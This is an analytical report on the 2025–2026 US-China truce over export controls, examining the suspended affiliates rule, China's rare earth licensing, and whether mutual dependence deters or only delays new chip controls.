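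The word "suspended" is misleading here because, in practice, MOFCOM has replaced a ban with case-by-case decisions and can still refuse applications involving any of these companies. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) says that an exporter who wants to supply one of the 16 must still apply to MOFCOM, which grants licences to applicants that meet its requirements. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) describes a similar approval process for the other 11.

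China also extended its suspension of sanctions on five US-related subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, according to the ministerial order in 凤凰网's *商务部：暂停2025年第6号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026). None of these suspensions covers the ten American firms, two of them rare earth producers, that MOFCOM added to its export control list in June 2026.

### The general licences

The White House had also promised that China would issue general licences for the benefit of American users and their suppliers around the world. If MOFCOM had issued them freely, the April 2025 controls would have remained law but made little difference to most civilian buyers.

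Chinese law makes general licences harder to get than that promise suggests. According to Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals*, a newsletter analysis of the regulations, the exporter in China has to apply, rather than the foreign buyer. The exporter needs a working internal compliance system, a record of past exports, and reasonably stable sales channels and end users. The licence names the items and the end users and lasts up to three years, compared with six months for the rare earth licences that MOFCOM had been issuing.

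Rules from 2009 also required applicants to have sought at least 30 or 40 ordinary licences a year, depending on the type of general licence, for two years running. A large magnet manufacturer that supplies the same carmaker every month could meet conditions like these, but a small trader with changing customers probably could not. Because applicants must identify end users, MOFCOM can also exclude defence contractors. Pillsbury mentioned reports in November 2025 that China was considering a "validated end-user" system for this purpose.

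MOFCOM committed to much less than the White House described. On 12 October 2025, two weeks before the Kuala Lumpur talks, a ministry spokesperson said that China would "actively consider" general licences and licence exemptions to help compliant trade. The offer was not specific to the United States, included no dates or quantities, and did not reappear in the ministry's statement on the talks. Geopolitechs, relying on the American account of what Chinese officials had accepted, concluded that China was keeping its controls but had agreed to let eligible companies hold their licences for longer.

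Events in 2026 suggest that whatever general licences MOFCOM issued did not amount to the "de facto removal" of controls that the White House had announced. After Trump and Xi met again in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, the White House said that China would address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, as S&P Global (2026) reported. It said China would also address concerns about its restrictions on rare earth processing equipment and technology. The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026), a Reuters report, stated that the April 2025 controls were still tightly restricting some exports. MOFCOM's summary of the May summit did not mention rare earths.

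The four materials named in May come under different rules, which limits what we can infer from the shortages about general licences. Yttrium and scandium are subject to the April 2025 controls, so their shortages are the clearest evidence that licensing was still holding back supply. Indium comes under the separate 2025 announcement on tungsten and other metals, and the White House had not included it among the materials that general licences would cover. Neodymium itself needs no licence, although some magnets containing it do. The May statement is consistent with MOFCOM having given long licences to several magnet manufacturers while still tightly restricting exports of yttrium and scandium.

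### The September 2026 talks and the two-month extension

Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the eighth round of trade talks since early 2025, in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Xi was about to visit Washington for a summit with Trump. According to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026), which gives MOFCOM's account, the two governments agreed to:

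- set up a Board of Trade, with a working group on agriculture, and a separate Board of Investment
- cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, with around 90 percent of the products going down to the normal rates for trading partners
- include American coal in those tariff cuts, to help Chinese imports in 2027 and 2028
- start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, led by Bessent and He, with a channel for communicating about AI incidents
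- extend the Kuala Lumpur arrangements, which include the paired suspensions, to 10 January 2027.

MOFCOM's account mentions neither rare earth licences nor AI chips. On export controls, then, the reported result of the round was more time.

MOFCOM gave two reasons for the short extension. Both governments would have time to assess how well each had carried out the existing terms and to consider what should come next. A fixed period, combined with continuing talks, would also give companies a "relatively stable and predictable" environment. The ministry expected the two sides to seek a further extension through high-level contacts before the end of the year.

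Bessent said negotiators had met to see if they "could do a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", in an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He did not promise to finish a bigger deal by January, and he left open continuing the current arrangement. He also complained that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling behind on another pledge to buy American farm goods. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) puts that second pledge at $17 billion.

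Neither official explanation accounts for the choice of two months over three or six. Bessent's complaint suggests one motive, since Washington has little reason to grant another full year if it thinks China is behind on its purchases. A short extension lets Washington threaten an early return of the affiliates rule while those purchases continue. It also lets Beijing threaten an early return of its own suspended controls, and the implementation MOFCOM wanted to "assess" may well have included American conduct.

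The legal notices followed about six weeks later. BIS filed its extension on the afternoon of 5 November, and He held a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, the next day. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists the other extensions published between 6 and 9 November. The United States extended 178 exemptions from its tariffs on Chinese goods and the suspension of its shipping measures. China extended the suspension of its own port fees and of a 24 percent tariff on American goods, but kept a 10 percent tariff in place.

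### Why suspension differs from repeal

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order in December 2026 for a machine that takes four months to build. The Chinese customer is not on the Entity List but is 60 percent owned by a company that is. Under the suspension, the manufacturer may be able to ship the same machine today without a licence. By April the affiliates rule may be back, and the sale would then require a licence that BIS might well refuse. Repealing the rule would have removed this risk, but under a two-month suspension the manufacturer might decline the order, ask for payment in advance, or write a cancellation clause into the contract. The suspended rule can therefore still discourage sales, especially of expensive equipment with long delivery times.

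The temporary general licence that softened the original rule had dates in late 2025, and the bureau's extension notice does not provide for a new one. The bureau filed that notice less than a week before the affiliates rule was due to take effect again, and MOFCOM announced the extension for gallium and related materials only three days before the existing suspension expired. Bessent had announced the general extension in September, but his announcement had no legal force.

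Pillsbury advised its clients to keep tracing the Chinese content in their supply chains and to keep export control records, because controls could return when the suspension ends or earlier. A buyer of Chinese materials that follows this advice bears much of the cost of complying with the suspended rules. It also has a reason to stockpile while the suspension lasts.

FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), a brief from a Washington institute that favours a harder line on China, argues that Beijing delayed its rules instead of cancelling them to keep its options open. Washington may have had the same reason for delaying its own rule. FDD notes that China's export control bureau was advertising for staff in October 2025 and planned its fastest growth since 2022. If the bureau has filled those posts, MOFCOM should be better able to enforce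 the October rules in 2027 than when it announced them.

Suspension has a fairly small legal advantage over repeal, at least for the United States. American law lets BIS issue export controls without advance notice or public consultation, so it could repeal the affiliates rule and reissue it at short notice. The political advantage is larger, because reissuing a repealed rule would be a new hostile act that China could call a breach of the truce. If a suspension expires, each government can say that it kept its word for the agreed period.

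Because the rules are suspended rather than repealed, a deadlock in talks would bring back the affiliates rule and the October 2025 rules at almost the same time, even if neither government had decided to escalate. Both governments therefore have a reason to keep meeting, and each can ask for something in return for another extension. The threat may weaken if they extend the suspensions so often that companies stop expecting the rules to return, but one extension is too few to judge.

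Either government can end its suspensions before January, because each is a national measure that the government that issued it can withdraw. China has already said that its tariff suspension depends on what the United States does. Washington has talked of replacing an earlier set of tariffs, which Chinese officials say had been ruled invalid, with new ones under a different trade law. According to Ma, China's tariff commission said it would watch American actions and adjust its own tariffs accordingly.

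## The main views on whether the two dependences restrain both sides

Analysts disagree about how strongly the possible return of the suspended rules restrains Washington and Beijing. Some think China has won a lasting say over American export controls. Others think that each country now restrains the other, that both are using a quiet period to prepare for the next dispute, or that China's advantage will fade while the American one lasts. Several analysts hold parts of more than one view.

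### When a dependence can serve as a weapon

The two countries buy thousands of products from each other, but few would be useful as economic weapons. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) sets three conditions for a true chokepoint. One country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. The country that cuts off supply must also be able to hurt its target badly while doing little harm to itself.

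Many apparent weapons fail this test. The United States takes only about 13 percent of the world's imports, so a country shut out by American tariffs can still sell to almost everyone else. In January 2020 China supplied about three-quarters of the medical masks the United States imported. Shortages followed when Beijing curbed exports, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Tariffs on Canada would do great damage there, but they would also raise fuel and electricity prices in the United States.

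Rare earths meet all three conditions. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 percent of the American supply of neodymium would cut US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. The comparison probably overstates the damage China's current controls could do, because neodymium is not among the licensed elements. It also leaves out any harm to manufacturers in China. But even if the ratio of US to Chinese losses were a tenth as large, China could do far more damage than it suffered.

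AI chips also come close to passing, since Nvidia alone has more than 85 percent of the market. But American chip controls are meant to weaken China's technology industry, so they work only while they are in force. China, by contrast, can change American policy just by threatening to cut off magnets. When both governments hold back, Beijing therefore keeps most of its leverage, while Washington loses the value of every control it doesn't impose.

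A country needs more than control of a chokepoint to win a contest. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, uses a standard from Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser. Under it, a country has "escalation dominance" only if it supplies something the other cannot quickly replace and can also neutralise or tolerate the other's retaliation. Neither the United States nor China meets both conditions.

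The economist Adam Posen argued in April 2025 that China had the advantage in a trade war with the United States. Fishman replies that the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are much harder to replace than Chinese refineries. He thinks Washington has the means to win such a contest but has lacked the will to bear the economic pain.

### A Chinese veto over American export controls

Henrietta Levin of CSIS makes the strongest case that Beijing came out ahead. In *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China* (2026), published just before the May summit in Beijing, she argues that Washington gave China "an effective veto" over how it responds to certain security threats. Earlier administrations discussed those threats with Chinese officials and sometimes chose not to act, but they did not negotiate over that choice. In Levin's account, Washington began to do so at Busan, where it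 shelved the affiliates rule and agreed to forgo new export controls aimed specifically at Chinese entities. Shelving the rule was an unusually large concession because the rule strengthened every control that relied on the lists, whether or not the listed firms were Chinese.

Levin rejects the comparison with Cold War arms control because nuclear treaties placed the same limits on the same kinds of weapon. At Busan, she argues, China set aside only its most severe rare earth restrictions, while the United States gave up new export controls in every field, from technology to cybersecurity and nonproliferation. The United States will need Chinese rare earths for some time, so later presidents may find the arrangement hard to escape.

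She also thinks Washington has become worse at bargaining. American diplomats used to offer Chinese leaders ceremony in return for policy changes. Trump wants visibly warm relations with Xi, so Beijing can offer him ceremony and ask for changes in American policy. The treasury secretary now leads the American negotiations, whereas the officials who usually prepared earlier summits were wary of trading security for commerce.

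Levin's argument is weakest where it relies on a promise to issue no new controls, because the terms that the two governments published after Busan do not include one. Some understanding probably existed, since CSIS had inferred an implicit promise from the June 2025 deal and Hass writes that Trump agreed at Busan to pause further technological restrictions. But an unwritten promise covers only what both governments understood it to cover. Six months after Levin's article, BIS issued the remote-access rule, which a veto in the strict sense would have stopped.

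Ratner and Danby (2026), in *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, agree that the Trump administration backed down in 2025, which they blame on its failure to prepare threats of its own, but they think the United States can recover. Nearly 70 percent of China's foreign trade uses dollars or passes through dollar-based banks, and about three-quarters of its crude oil comes from abroad, mostly by sea. They want Washington to prepare ways to restrict both, and to reserve the harshest financial measures for acts such as an attack on an ally or export restrictions that seriously endanger the American economy. They argue that finding new mineral suppliers would not be enough, because Beijing can probably find new targets faster than Washington can protect them.

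### Mutual vulnerability and the nuclear comparison

Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, defend the comparison that Levin rejects. They call the relationship "economic mutually assured destruction", though by destruction they mean severe economic disruption. In nuclear strategy, neither side attacks because the other could still strike back. In the economic version, the United States can withhold advanced processors and the software for designing them, and China can withhold refined rare earths. The two weapons don't have to be equal, as long as the weaker side can do more damage than the stronger side will accept.

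That is a fair answer to Levin's complaint about symmetry, at least in theory, because a lopsided bargain can still restrain both parties. Natalucci and Rebucci expect several years of "unstable stability", in which disputes flare up and end when both governments back down. Meanwhile, the rivalry would move to subsidies, technical standards, recruiting skilled workers and pressuring third countries.

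They test their theory against an older one, in which the United States can coerce China but not vice versa. If the older theory were right, China would give way or retaliate symbolically, and companies would worry only about American restrictions. If vulnerability is mutual, both governments should escalate and then stand down while keeping their legal powers, and companies should start to worry about Chinese restrictions too. The events of 2025 fit the second pattern, as do earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. American technology restrictions dominated the discussion of export controls on these calls until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 Chinese rare earth restrictions were within ten percentage points of them.

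This is good evidence that China now has a serious economic weapon, but weaker evidence that each government feels restrained by the other's. Levin would also expect each government to suspend its newest rules and keep its legal powers, as would an analyst who thinks both are merely preparing for the next round. The earnings calls show what worries companies, and governments may be deterred by other things.

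The nuclear comparison also has limits. A missile launch is unmistakable, but MOFCOM can slow licences gradually without announcing it. Each slowdown also gives foreign buyers a reason to find other suppliers, and countries have no similar way to escape a nuclear threat.

In *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade*, an Asia Society forecast for 2026, Kelly and Hirson describe a "tenuous new equilibrium" in which each government recognises how much harm the other could do. But the same recognition pushes both to reduce their dependence, which gradually removes the reason for restraint. In late 2025, Bessent described the truce as an equilibrium that the two countries would try to maintain for twelve months, while also setting a timeline of 18 to 24 months for reducing American dependence on Chinese rare earths. Natalucci and Rebucci think meaningful independence in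 processing is at least five years away.

Kelly and Hirson also expected both governments to keep adopting technology controls, each testing how far it could go without provoking retaliation. A modest new American control is therefore compatible with mutual deterrence. Only a severe control, imposed when the US government fully expected China to cut off rare earths in response, would clearly contradict it. The theory is hard to refute because almost any control that passes without a crisis can be called modest.

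Sun (2026) similarly argues in *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit* that mutual dependence explains the limits on escalation better than individual summits do. The summits have still produced official terms for the relationship, most of them Chinese.

### How the Chinese government describes the relationship

Chinese officials speak of cooperation and stability rather than a balance of threats. Xi told Trump at Busan that business ties should be the anchor of the relationship and warned against "a vicious cycle of mutual retaliation", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025). In May 2026 the two leaders adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability". The ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) defines this as cooperation as the mainstay,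 competition within proper limits, manageable differences and the expectation of lasting peace.

The part about competition bears most directly on export controls. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that it rules out zero-sum games, in which one country gains at the other's expense, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026). Jia Min, a Shanghai scholar interviewed in Pekingnology's *Beijing’s new language for managing competition with the U.S* (2026), notes that Beijing used to avoid the word "competition" and now accepts it within bounds. Jia's examples of practices outside those bounds include trade barriers and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for American rules that reach companies abroad. On that reading, much of what BIS does would breach the agreed vision, while Chinese mineral licensing goes unmentioned.

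Beijing used the same language against the remote-access rule. On 17 November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said the rule ran counter to the two countries' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). MOFCOM said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). This is an ordinary deterrent threat, because Washington could still avoid the countermeasures by changing course.

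Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither chips nor rare earths in its account of the meeting. The official statements show that Beijing considers new American controls a breach of an understanding, but not how it would respond to them.

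### A truce that both governments use to prepare

Jonathan Czin, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubts that the relationship is stable in any useful sense. His *The False Promise of U.S.-China Stability* (2026) calls it a stalemate of "mutually assured disruption" and argues that what matters is which country uses the stalemate better. In his view, Beijing wants relief from American pressure, with as few concessions as possible, so that it can strengthen itself for the next round. The May summit provided that relief in return for only ceremony and modest commercial deals. Meanwhile, he argues, the United States has spent its attention and military strength on a war with Iran.

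China began preparing well before the truce. Czin (2026) writes in *An America adrift risks falling behind China* that China has been making itself immune to American economic penalties while increasing other countries' dependence on its market, goods and technology. If so, China's restraint in 2026 is a poor guide to how it will act a few years later, when American penalties may hurt it less.

Hass, also at Brookings, makes a similar forecast in *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*. He considers a lasting improvement and an angry break, but thinks both governments will most likely buy time and "build insulation". Exploiting a chokepoint now would invite retaliation and leave both countries worse off. Whichever country cuts its dependence faster will later have more freedom to act.

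Officials on both sides seem to think this way. According to the Atlantic Council's *The myth of US-China stability*, Trump's team takes stability to mean avoiding a confrontation while gaining time to build American leverage. A War on the Rocks analysis interprets Xi's phrase as describing the middle stage of a long struggle, in which the weaker side steadies relations with a stronger opponent and keeps improving its position. FDD (2026) argues that each pause also prepares the next round of pressure.

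All of this is consistent with mutual vulnerability in the short run, because a government that has been deterred behaves much like one that is waiting for a better moment. The two differ in how they use the time and in what they do once their dependence falls.

### Why chip controls may last longer

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, argues that American chip controls would outlast a Chinese rare earth ban if both governments pushed their chokepoints to the limit. In his view, the chip controls have the advantage on all five measures he considers: how long each restriction works, how easily the target can replace the product, how precisely the restriction hits, whether using it weakens it, and how much it strains the country imposing it.

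Camba argues that a rare earth ban undermines itself. Prices rise, and governments share the risk of new mines and refineries that were previously too expensive. The new supply then weakens the next ban. Japan diversified in this way after a dispute with China in 2010, when prices rose tenfold by some estimates. Western countries developed the main separation techniques decades ago and can rebuild the plants. A ban also hurts Chinese magnet manufacturers, who pay more for the same materials as traders hold back stock. A Chinese benchmark price for neodymium and praseodymium oxide rose by about 40 percent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments.

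American chip controls can be much more selective, because BIS sets exact performance thresholds. Chinese companies that buy slower, permitted chips help pay for the next generation of American chips, so the technology gap reopens as they try to close it. Smuggling has not closed it either. Camba cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that about 140,000 advanced processors reached China illegally in 2024, which would be only 6 to 10 percent of the country's AI computing capacity.

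He concedes that the new supply projects would blunt China's advantage only by the early 2030s, and that heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace than the lighter ones. He also accepts that the Chinese threat secured the pause in the affiliates rule. China's leverage can therefore still decide American policy in 2027, even if it runs out in 2031.

Camba's case for the chip controls is weaker. He credits them with denying China advanced processors and also with keeping Chinese firms dependent through permitted sales, such as Nvidia's H200. Both effects are possible, but every extra sale weakens the first. He also expects a cut-off to produce new suppliers of rare earths but not of chips. Chinese chipmakers face a harder task than Western refiners. Natalucci and Rebucci estimate that China is 5 to 10 years from producing its own design software or the most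 advanced lithography machines. But Kelly and Hirson report that China's leaders are increasingly confident they can end American control of advanced chips within several years. If those leaders are right, US leverage from chips may not last much longer than China's leverage from rare earths.

### The condition for deterrence

The disagreement is easier to follow with a simple formula. Suppose Washington is considering a new compute control. Let B be the control's benefit to the United States, p the chance that China responds by cutting off rare earths, and C the cost of that cut-off to the United States. Washington holds back when

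B < p × C

In words, it holds back when the benefit is smaller than the chance of retaliation multiplied by the cost.

In a purely illustrative case, an export control is worth $25 billion to Washington, a rare earth cut-off in response would cost $100 billion, and the chance of a cut-off is 50 percent. The expected cost is $50 billion, twice the benefit, so Washington holds back. If the chance were only 20 percent, the expected cost would be $20 billion and Washington would go ahead.

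Strictly, p should include only the retaliation that the new control would cause. If there was already a 30 percent chance that China would cut off supplies whatever Washington did, the control would add only 20 percentage points, for an expected cost of $20 billion, and Washington would again go ahead. A threat deters only if the other side expects to avoid the punishment by complying. Hass reports that American officials complained in 2026 that China was only partly meeting its rare earth obligations. Any supplies China withholds during the truce reduce what the United States would lose by breaking it.

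Beijing faces the same calculation over its own new controls. Natalucci and Rebucci think the condition holds for both governments, while Levin thinks it constrains Washington far more than Beijing.

The proposed remedies also fit the formula. New mines and refineries would reduce C. The threats that Ratner and Danby want to prepare would reduce p, because Beijing would hesitate to retaliate if it expected something worse in return. Fishman's point about the low American tolerance for pain suggests that C feels larger to a president than an economist would estimate. Washington could make it feel somewhat smaller by building public support before a confrontation.

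Washington can also choose a narrower control, which brings less benefit but may be much less likely to provoke retaliation. So even a strong deterrent might not stop new controls altogether, and the first sign of deterrence could be narrower controls.

### From deterrence to delay

Now suppose new suppliers reduce the cost of a cut-off by $20 billion a year, while the chance of retaliation stays at 50 percent. The table shows what Washington does if the control keeps its full value, and what it does if better chips from Chinese companies reduce that value by $5 billion a year. All amounts are illustrative and in billions of dollars.

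| Year | Cost of a cut-off | Expected cost | Benefit, if constant | Washington's choice | Benefit, if shrinking | Washington's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 | Hold back | 25 | Hold back |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 25 | Hold back | 20 | Hold back |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 25 | Hold back | 15 | Hold back |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 25 | Impose | 10 | Hold back |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 25 | Impose | 5 | Hold back |

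If the benefit of the control stays constant, Washington imposes it in year 3, so the Chinese threat delays the control by three years but does not prevent it. If the benefit shrinks, Washington never imposes the control, because by year 4, when it has little to fear from a cut-off, the control would bring little benefit.

Whether China's leverage deters the United States from tightening chip export controls or only delays it depends on both US dependence on Chinese rare earths and Chinese dependence on US chips. If US dependence falls, Washington will be freer to tighten controls, but doing so will be worthwhile only if China still depends heavily enough on US chips.

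Delay can also do harm in itself. Ratner and Danby raise the possibility of AI systems that improve their own capabilities, which could give the first country to build them a lasting and growing advantage. If so, a compute control imposed three years late might achieve very little.

The real numbers are much less certain than those in the table. If a cut-off cost $600 billion, as in Fishman's neodymium example, even a 5 percent chance of one would outweigh any control worth less than $30 billion. C covers everything China could withhold, so it would not fall to zero once enough magnet plants had opened elsewhere. Fishman also lists pharmaceuticals and batteries among China's chokepoints. When China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone manufacturer, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone.

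### The temptation to use leverage before it fades

Beijing also has reason to worry about a falling C. Suppose it wants a concession that Washington would make only if a cut-off threatened to cost at least $60 billion. In the table, Beijing can demand it at any time up to year 2, but by year 3 the threat is too small. A government that expects its leverage to fade therefore has a reason to use it early, even without provocation, so the years before deterrence lapses could be more dangerous than the years after.

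Fishman describes the same dilemma for the United States. If Washington wants to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, it should let China become more dependent on American technology and keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve. If it wants to make China less capable of invading, it should cut off the technology now. The Trump administration has included supporters of both approaches. An American official who expects Chinese chips to catch up has the same reason to act soon as a Chinese official who sees new refineries opening abroad.

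Cutting off buyers makes them look harder for substitutes. That gives Beijing a reason to save its leverage, but only if restraint slows the substitution, which it may not. According to Kelly and Hirson, the October 2025 rules appear to have revived cooperation on critical minerals among the G7 countries, even though China had already suspended the rules. Beijing gains little by waiting if other governments are going to pay for new refineries regardless.

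China could instead try to slow its competitors. If its suspended controls on refining equipment and expertise return in January and MOFCOM enforces them strictly, C would fall more slowly and Beijing would have less reason to rush. But other governments would have a new reason to find equipment suppliers outside China.

### The facts in dispute

Four questions of fact would settle much of this disagreement:

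- Why did the United States suspend the affiliates rule? Levin, Fishman and Camba all credit the Chinese rare earth threat. If Washington had other sufficient reasons, the threat may be weaker than they believe.
- Were looser sales of AI chips part of the price? Fishman presents them as part of the American retreat, which would mean that China can use rare earths to reverse old controls as well as to block new ones. Camba treats the H200 sales as a way of keeping China dependent.
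- How has Washington behaved since the truce? If Beijing has a veto, new chip controls aimed at China should be rare or trivial. Mutual deterrence leaves more room for them, provided that Washington avoids the most provocative ones.
- How quickly is each country replacing what it buys from the other? Natalucci and Rebucci expect both dependences to last for several years. Camba expects the American one to fade first, which would turn deterrence into delay, while faster progress in Chinese chipmaking could leave Washington free to impose controls that no longer achieve much.

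## Whether the October rules caused the suspension of the affiliates rule

If the Chinese rare earth threat ended the affiliates rule, as Levin, Fishman and Camba believe, the rule would have stayed in force after 10 November 2025 had MOFCOM announced nothing on 9 October. Nobody can observe that alternative, but the record fits some explanations better than others. There are three main candidates:

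- **Coercion.** Washington wanted to keep the rule and gave it up because it feared losing rare earths.
- **Reciprocity.** Each government cancelled a measure it had just adopted and returned to its earlier position.
- **A deal in any case.** Trump wanted soybean sales, action on fentanyl, calmer trade and a summit, and would have given up the rule for these without any new Chinese threat.

These explanations overlap, since a government that gives in to a threat will often call the result a fair exchange, but they lead to different expectations.

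| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Officials valued the rule and offered other concessions first | Washington designed the rule to be traded away |
| Reciprocity | Both governments cancel all their recent measures and agree on the starting point | Some recent measures survive, or the two starting points differ |
| A deal in any case | Washington was willing to remove export controls before 9 October | Officials tie the suspension to rare earths alone |

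### What officials said about the exchange

On 30 October 2025 Bessent told Fox Business that Washington would suspend the affiliates rule for a year "in return for the suspension on [China's] rare-earth licensing regime", as Kharon reported. This is the most direct evidence available. Bessent led the American side of the talks and had little reason to invent such an exchange, because admitting it invited the charge that the administration had traded away a security measure. Four Democratic senators soon made that charge, as Senator Ron Wyden's office reported in *Wyden, Schumer, Warren, and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*. In the same interview Bessent said more loosely that China had paused its rules "in return for some things that the Chinese wanted", so suspending the affiliates rule may not have been the only American concession.

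MOFCOM also paired the affiliates rule with the measures of 9 October and dealt with tariffs and port fees separately. The White House did not pair specific US promises with Chinese ones, and BIS did not mention China or the talks in its suspension notice.

The two negotiating teams' statements make it hard to argue that BIS suspended the rule simply because exporters disliked it. TTNews' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*, a Bloomberg report, does describe technology companies' relief at escaping "a massive compliance headache", but their complaints don't explain the timing of the suspension or why China suspended something in return. The statements are less help in deciding whether the suspension was coerced or reciprocal, because both governments would have used much the same words in either case.

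### How Washington came to issue the rule

The affiliates rule's history makes it unlikely that Washington created it as a bargaining chip. If it had, giving the rule up would have been a small concession, and the coercion explanation would fail. *Businesses Face Sweeping Expansion of U.S. Export Controls* (Fillion and Vanderford, 2025) reports that Landon Heid, then Trump's nominee for a senior export control post, hinted at such a rule at a confirmation hearing in April 2025, and that officials had been considering a draft since at least May. When the rule came out, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that loopholes had "enabled exports that undermine American national security" (quoted by Kharon).

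The best account of the decision is a New York Times report of 30 October 2025, which Visit in Rajasthan reposted as *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths, National Security Controls Are Bargaining Chip*. The Commerce Department had told the rest of the administration that it was closing a loophole. Officials at the Treasury and elsewhere were surprised by how much the rule did, and some privately complained about Commerce's timing and lack of coordination. The report doesn't name who gave the final approval. But the Treasury officials' surprise suggests that the White House didn't order the rule as a bargaining chip, because the Treasury was running the talks with China and should have known how much the rule would do.

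The affiliates rule came at an odd time. By July the administration had frozen new export controls to protect the trade talks and a possible meeting with Xi, according to OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Some officials said that fear of losing Chinese magnets had left the United States hamstrung. In mid-September, after talks in Madrid, Bessent said that Chinese negotiators had obtained "the promise of things that won't happen rather than taking things off" (Reuters, in Air Freight News' *Bessent says TikTok ban threat won framework agreement with Chinese*). BIS issued the affiliates rule two weeks later.

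Bessent never specified what would not happen, and the administration later insisted that it had not promised to withhold export controls. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the "50%Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule"*, written when the rule appeared, raised the question of whether American agencies were working at cross-purposes. That seems the most likely explanation. The New York Times reported that the National Security Council, the White House body that would normally coordinate China policy, had lost much of its staff and influence.

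The coercion explanation therefore needs a qualification. The Commerce Department wanted the affiliates rule, but the Treasury, which gave it up, may have seen it as a mistake that had damaged its own negotiations. If so, China needed much less pressure to get the rule suspended, because the threat only had to help the Treasury prevail over Commerce. It would be risky to infer from this case that a similar threat could defeat a control that the president and the whole cabinet supported.

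The rule had defenders outside the Commerce Department. Burack (2025) praised it in *Commerce's 50% Rule Is a National Security Victory* for closing thousands of loopholes, nine days before Bessent announced its suspension. Christopher Padilla, an export control official under George W. Bush, told the New York Times that it made little sense to restrict a company but not the subsidiaries it controls. Giving up the rule was therefore somewhat damaging politically.

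### Cui Fan's case for a proportionate answer

The claim that the two suspensions were reciprocal is most plausible if China's October 2025 rules were a response to the affiliates rule. Cui Fan, a Beijing professor of trade law who serves on a MOFCOM advisory body, makes the fullest case that they were in a long post that Geopolitechs published in English as *Chinese Top Trade Expert*.

Cui starts with the US measures that preceded China's announcements of 9 October. BIS added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List on 12 September, just before the Madrid talks, and 11 more on 16 September, just after them. It issued the affiliates rule on 29 September and made another 16 mainland Chinese listings on 8 October. By Cui's count, Washington introduced about 20 restrictive measures between the Madrid talks and China's announcements.

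Cui then matches the Chinese provisions to American ones. No. 61 had a 50 percent rule, as BIS now did. Its controls on goods made abroad with Chinese technology resembled the foreign direct product rule. Its 0.1 percent threshold for Chinese content resembled the American "de minimis" rule, under which foreign goods need a US licence if they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. That share is usually 25 percent, but since October 2022 it has been zero for some advanced chip technology going to China.

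Finally, Cui compares the size of the two systems. The Chinese control list covered about 900 items and the American one more than 3,000. China had 82 organisations on its export control list, while BIS had listed more than 1,100 in mainland China, so an ownership test covered far more companies on the American side. Cui concludes that China responded in kind and with restraint.

American officials disagreed. One told the Financial Times that the affiliates rule was a "total pretext" and that Beijing "could not pull something so elaborate together in two weeks" (reprinted in The Irish Times, *Scott Bessent slams China*, 2025). Another said that Li Chenggang, a senior Chinese trade negotiator, had threatened in August to "retaliate beyond all expectations" if talks went badly, though without mentioning rare earths. Rush Doshi, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that a truly equivalent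 American step would be to require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of a chip made with US technology.

The critics have the better argument about reach. The length of a control list is a poor measure of how many transactions it affects. The affiliates rule applied to sales to companies owned by blacklisted firms, but No. 61 would have applied even when neither seller nor buyer had any connection with a blacklisted firm, as long as the goods contained enough listed Chinese material.

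The argument from long preparation is weaker. Cui concedes that China had been preparing for years, and traces the work to a Communist Party decision of 2019, a year before the export control law. FDD (2025) adds that Beijing had given provincial commerce offices the power to issue export licences. But a government can draft a measure long before it has a reason to use it. BIS had been working on its own rule since at least May, which does not show that later events had no influence on when it came out. China may well have had most of No. 61 ready and added the short 50 percent clause after 29 September.

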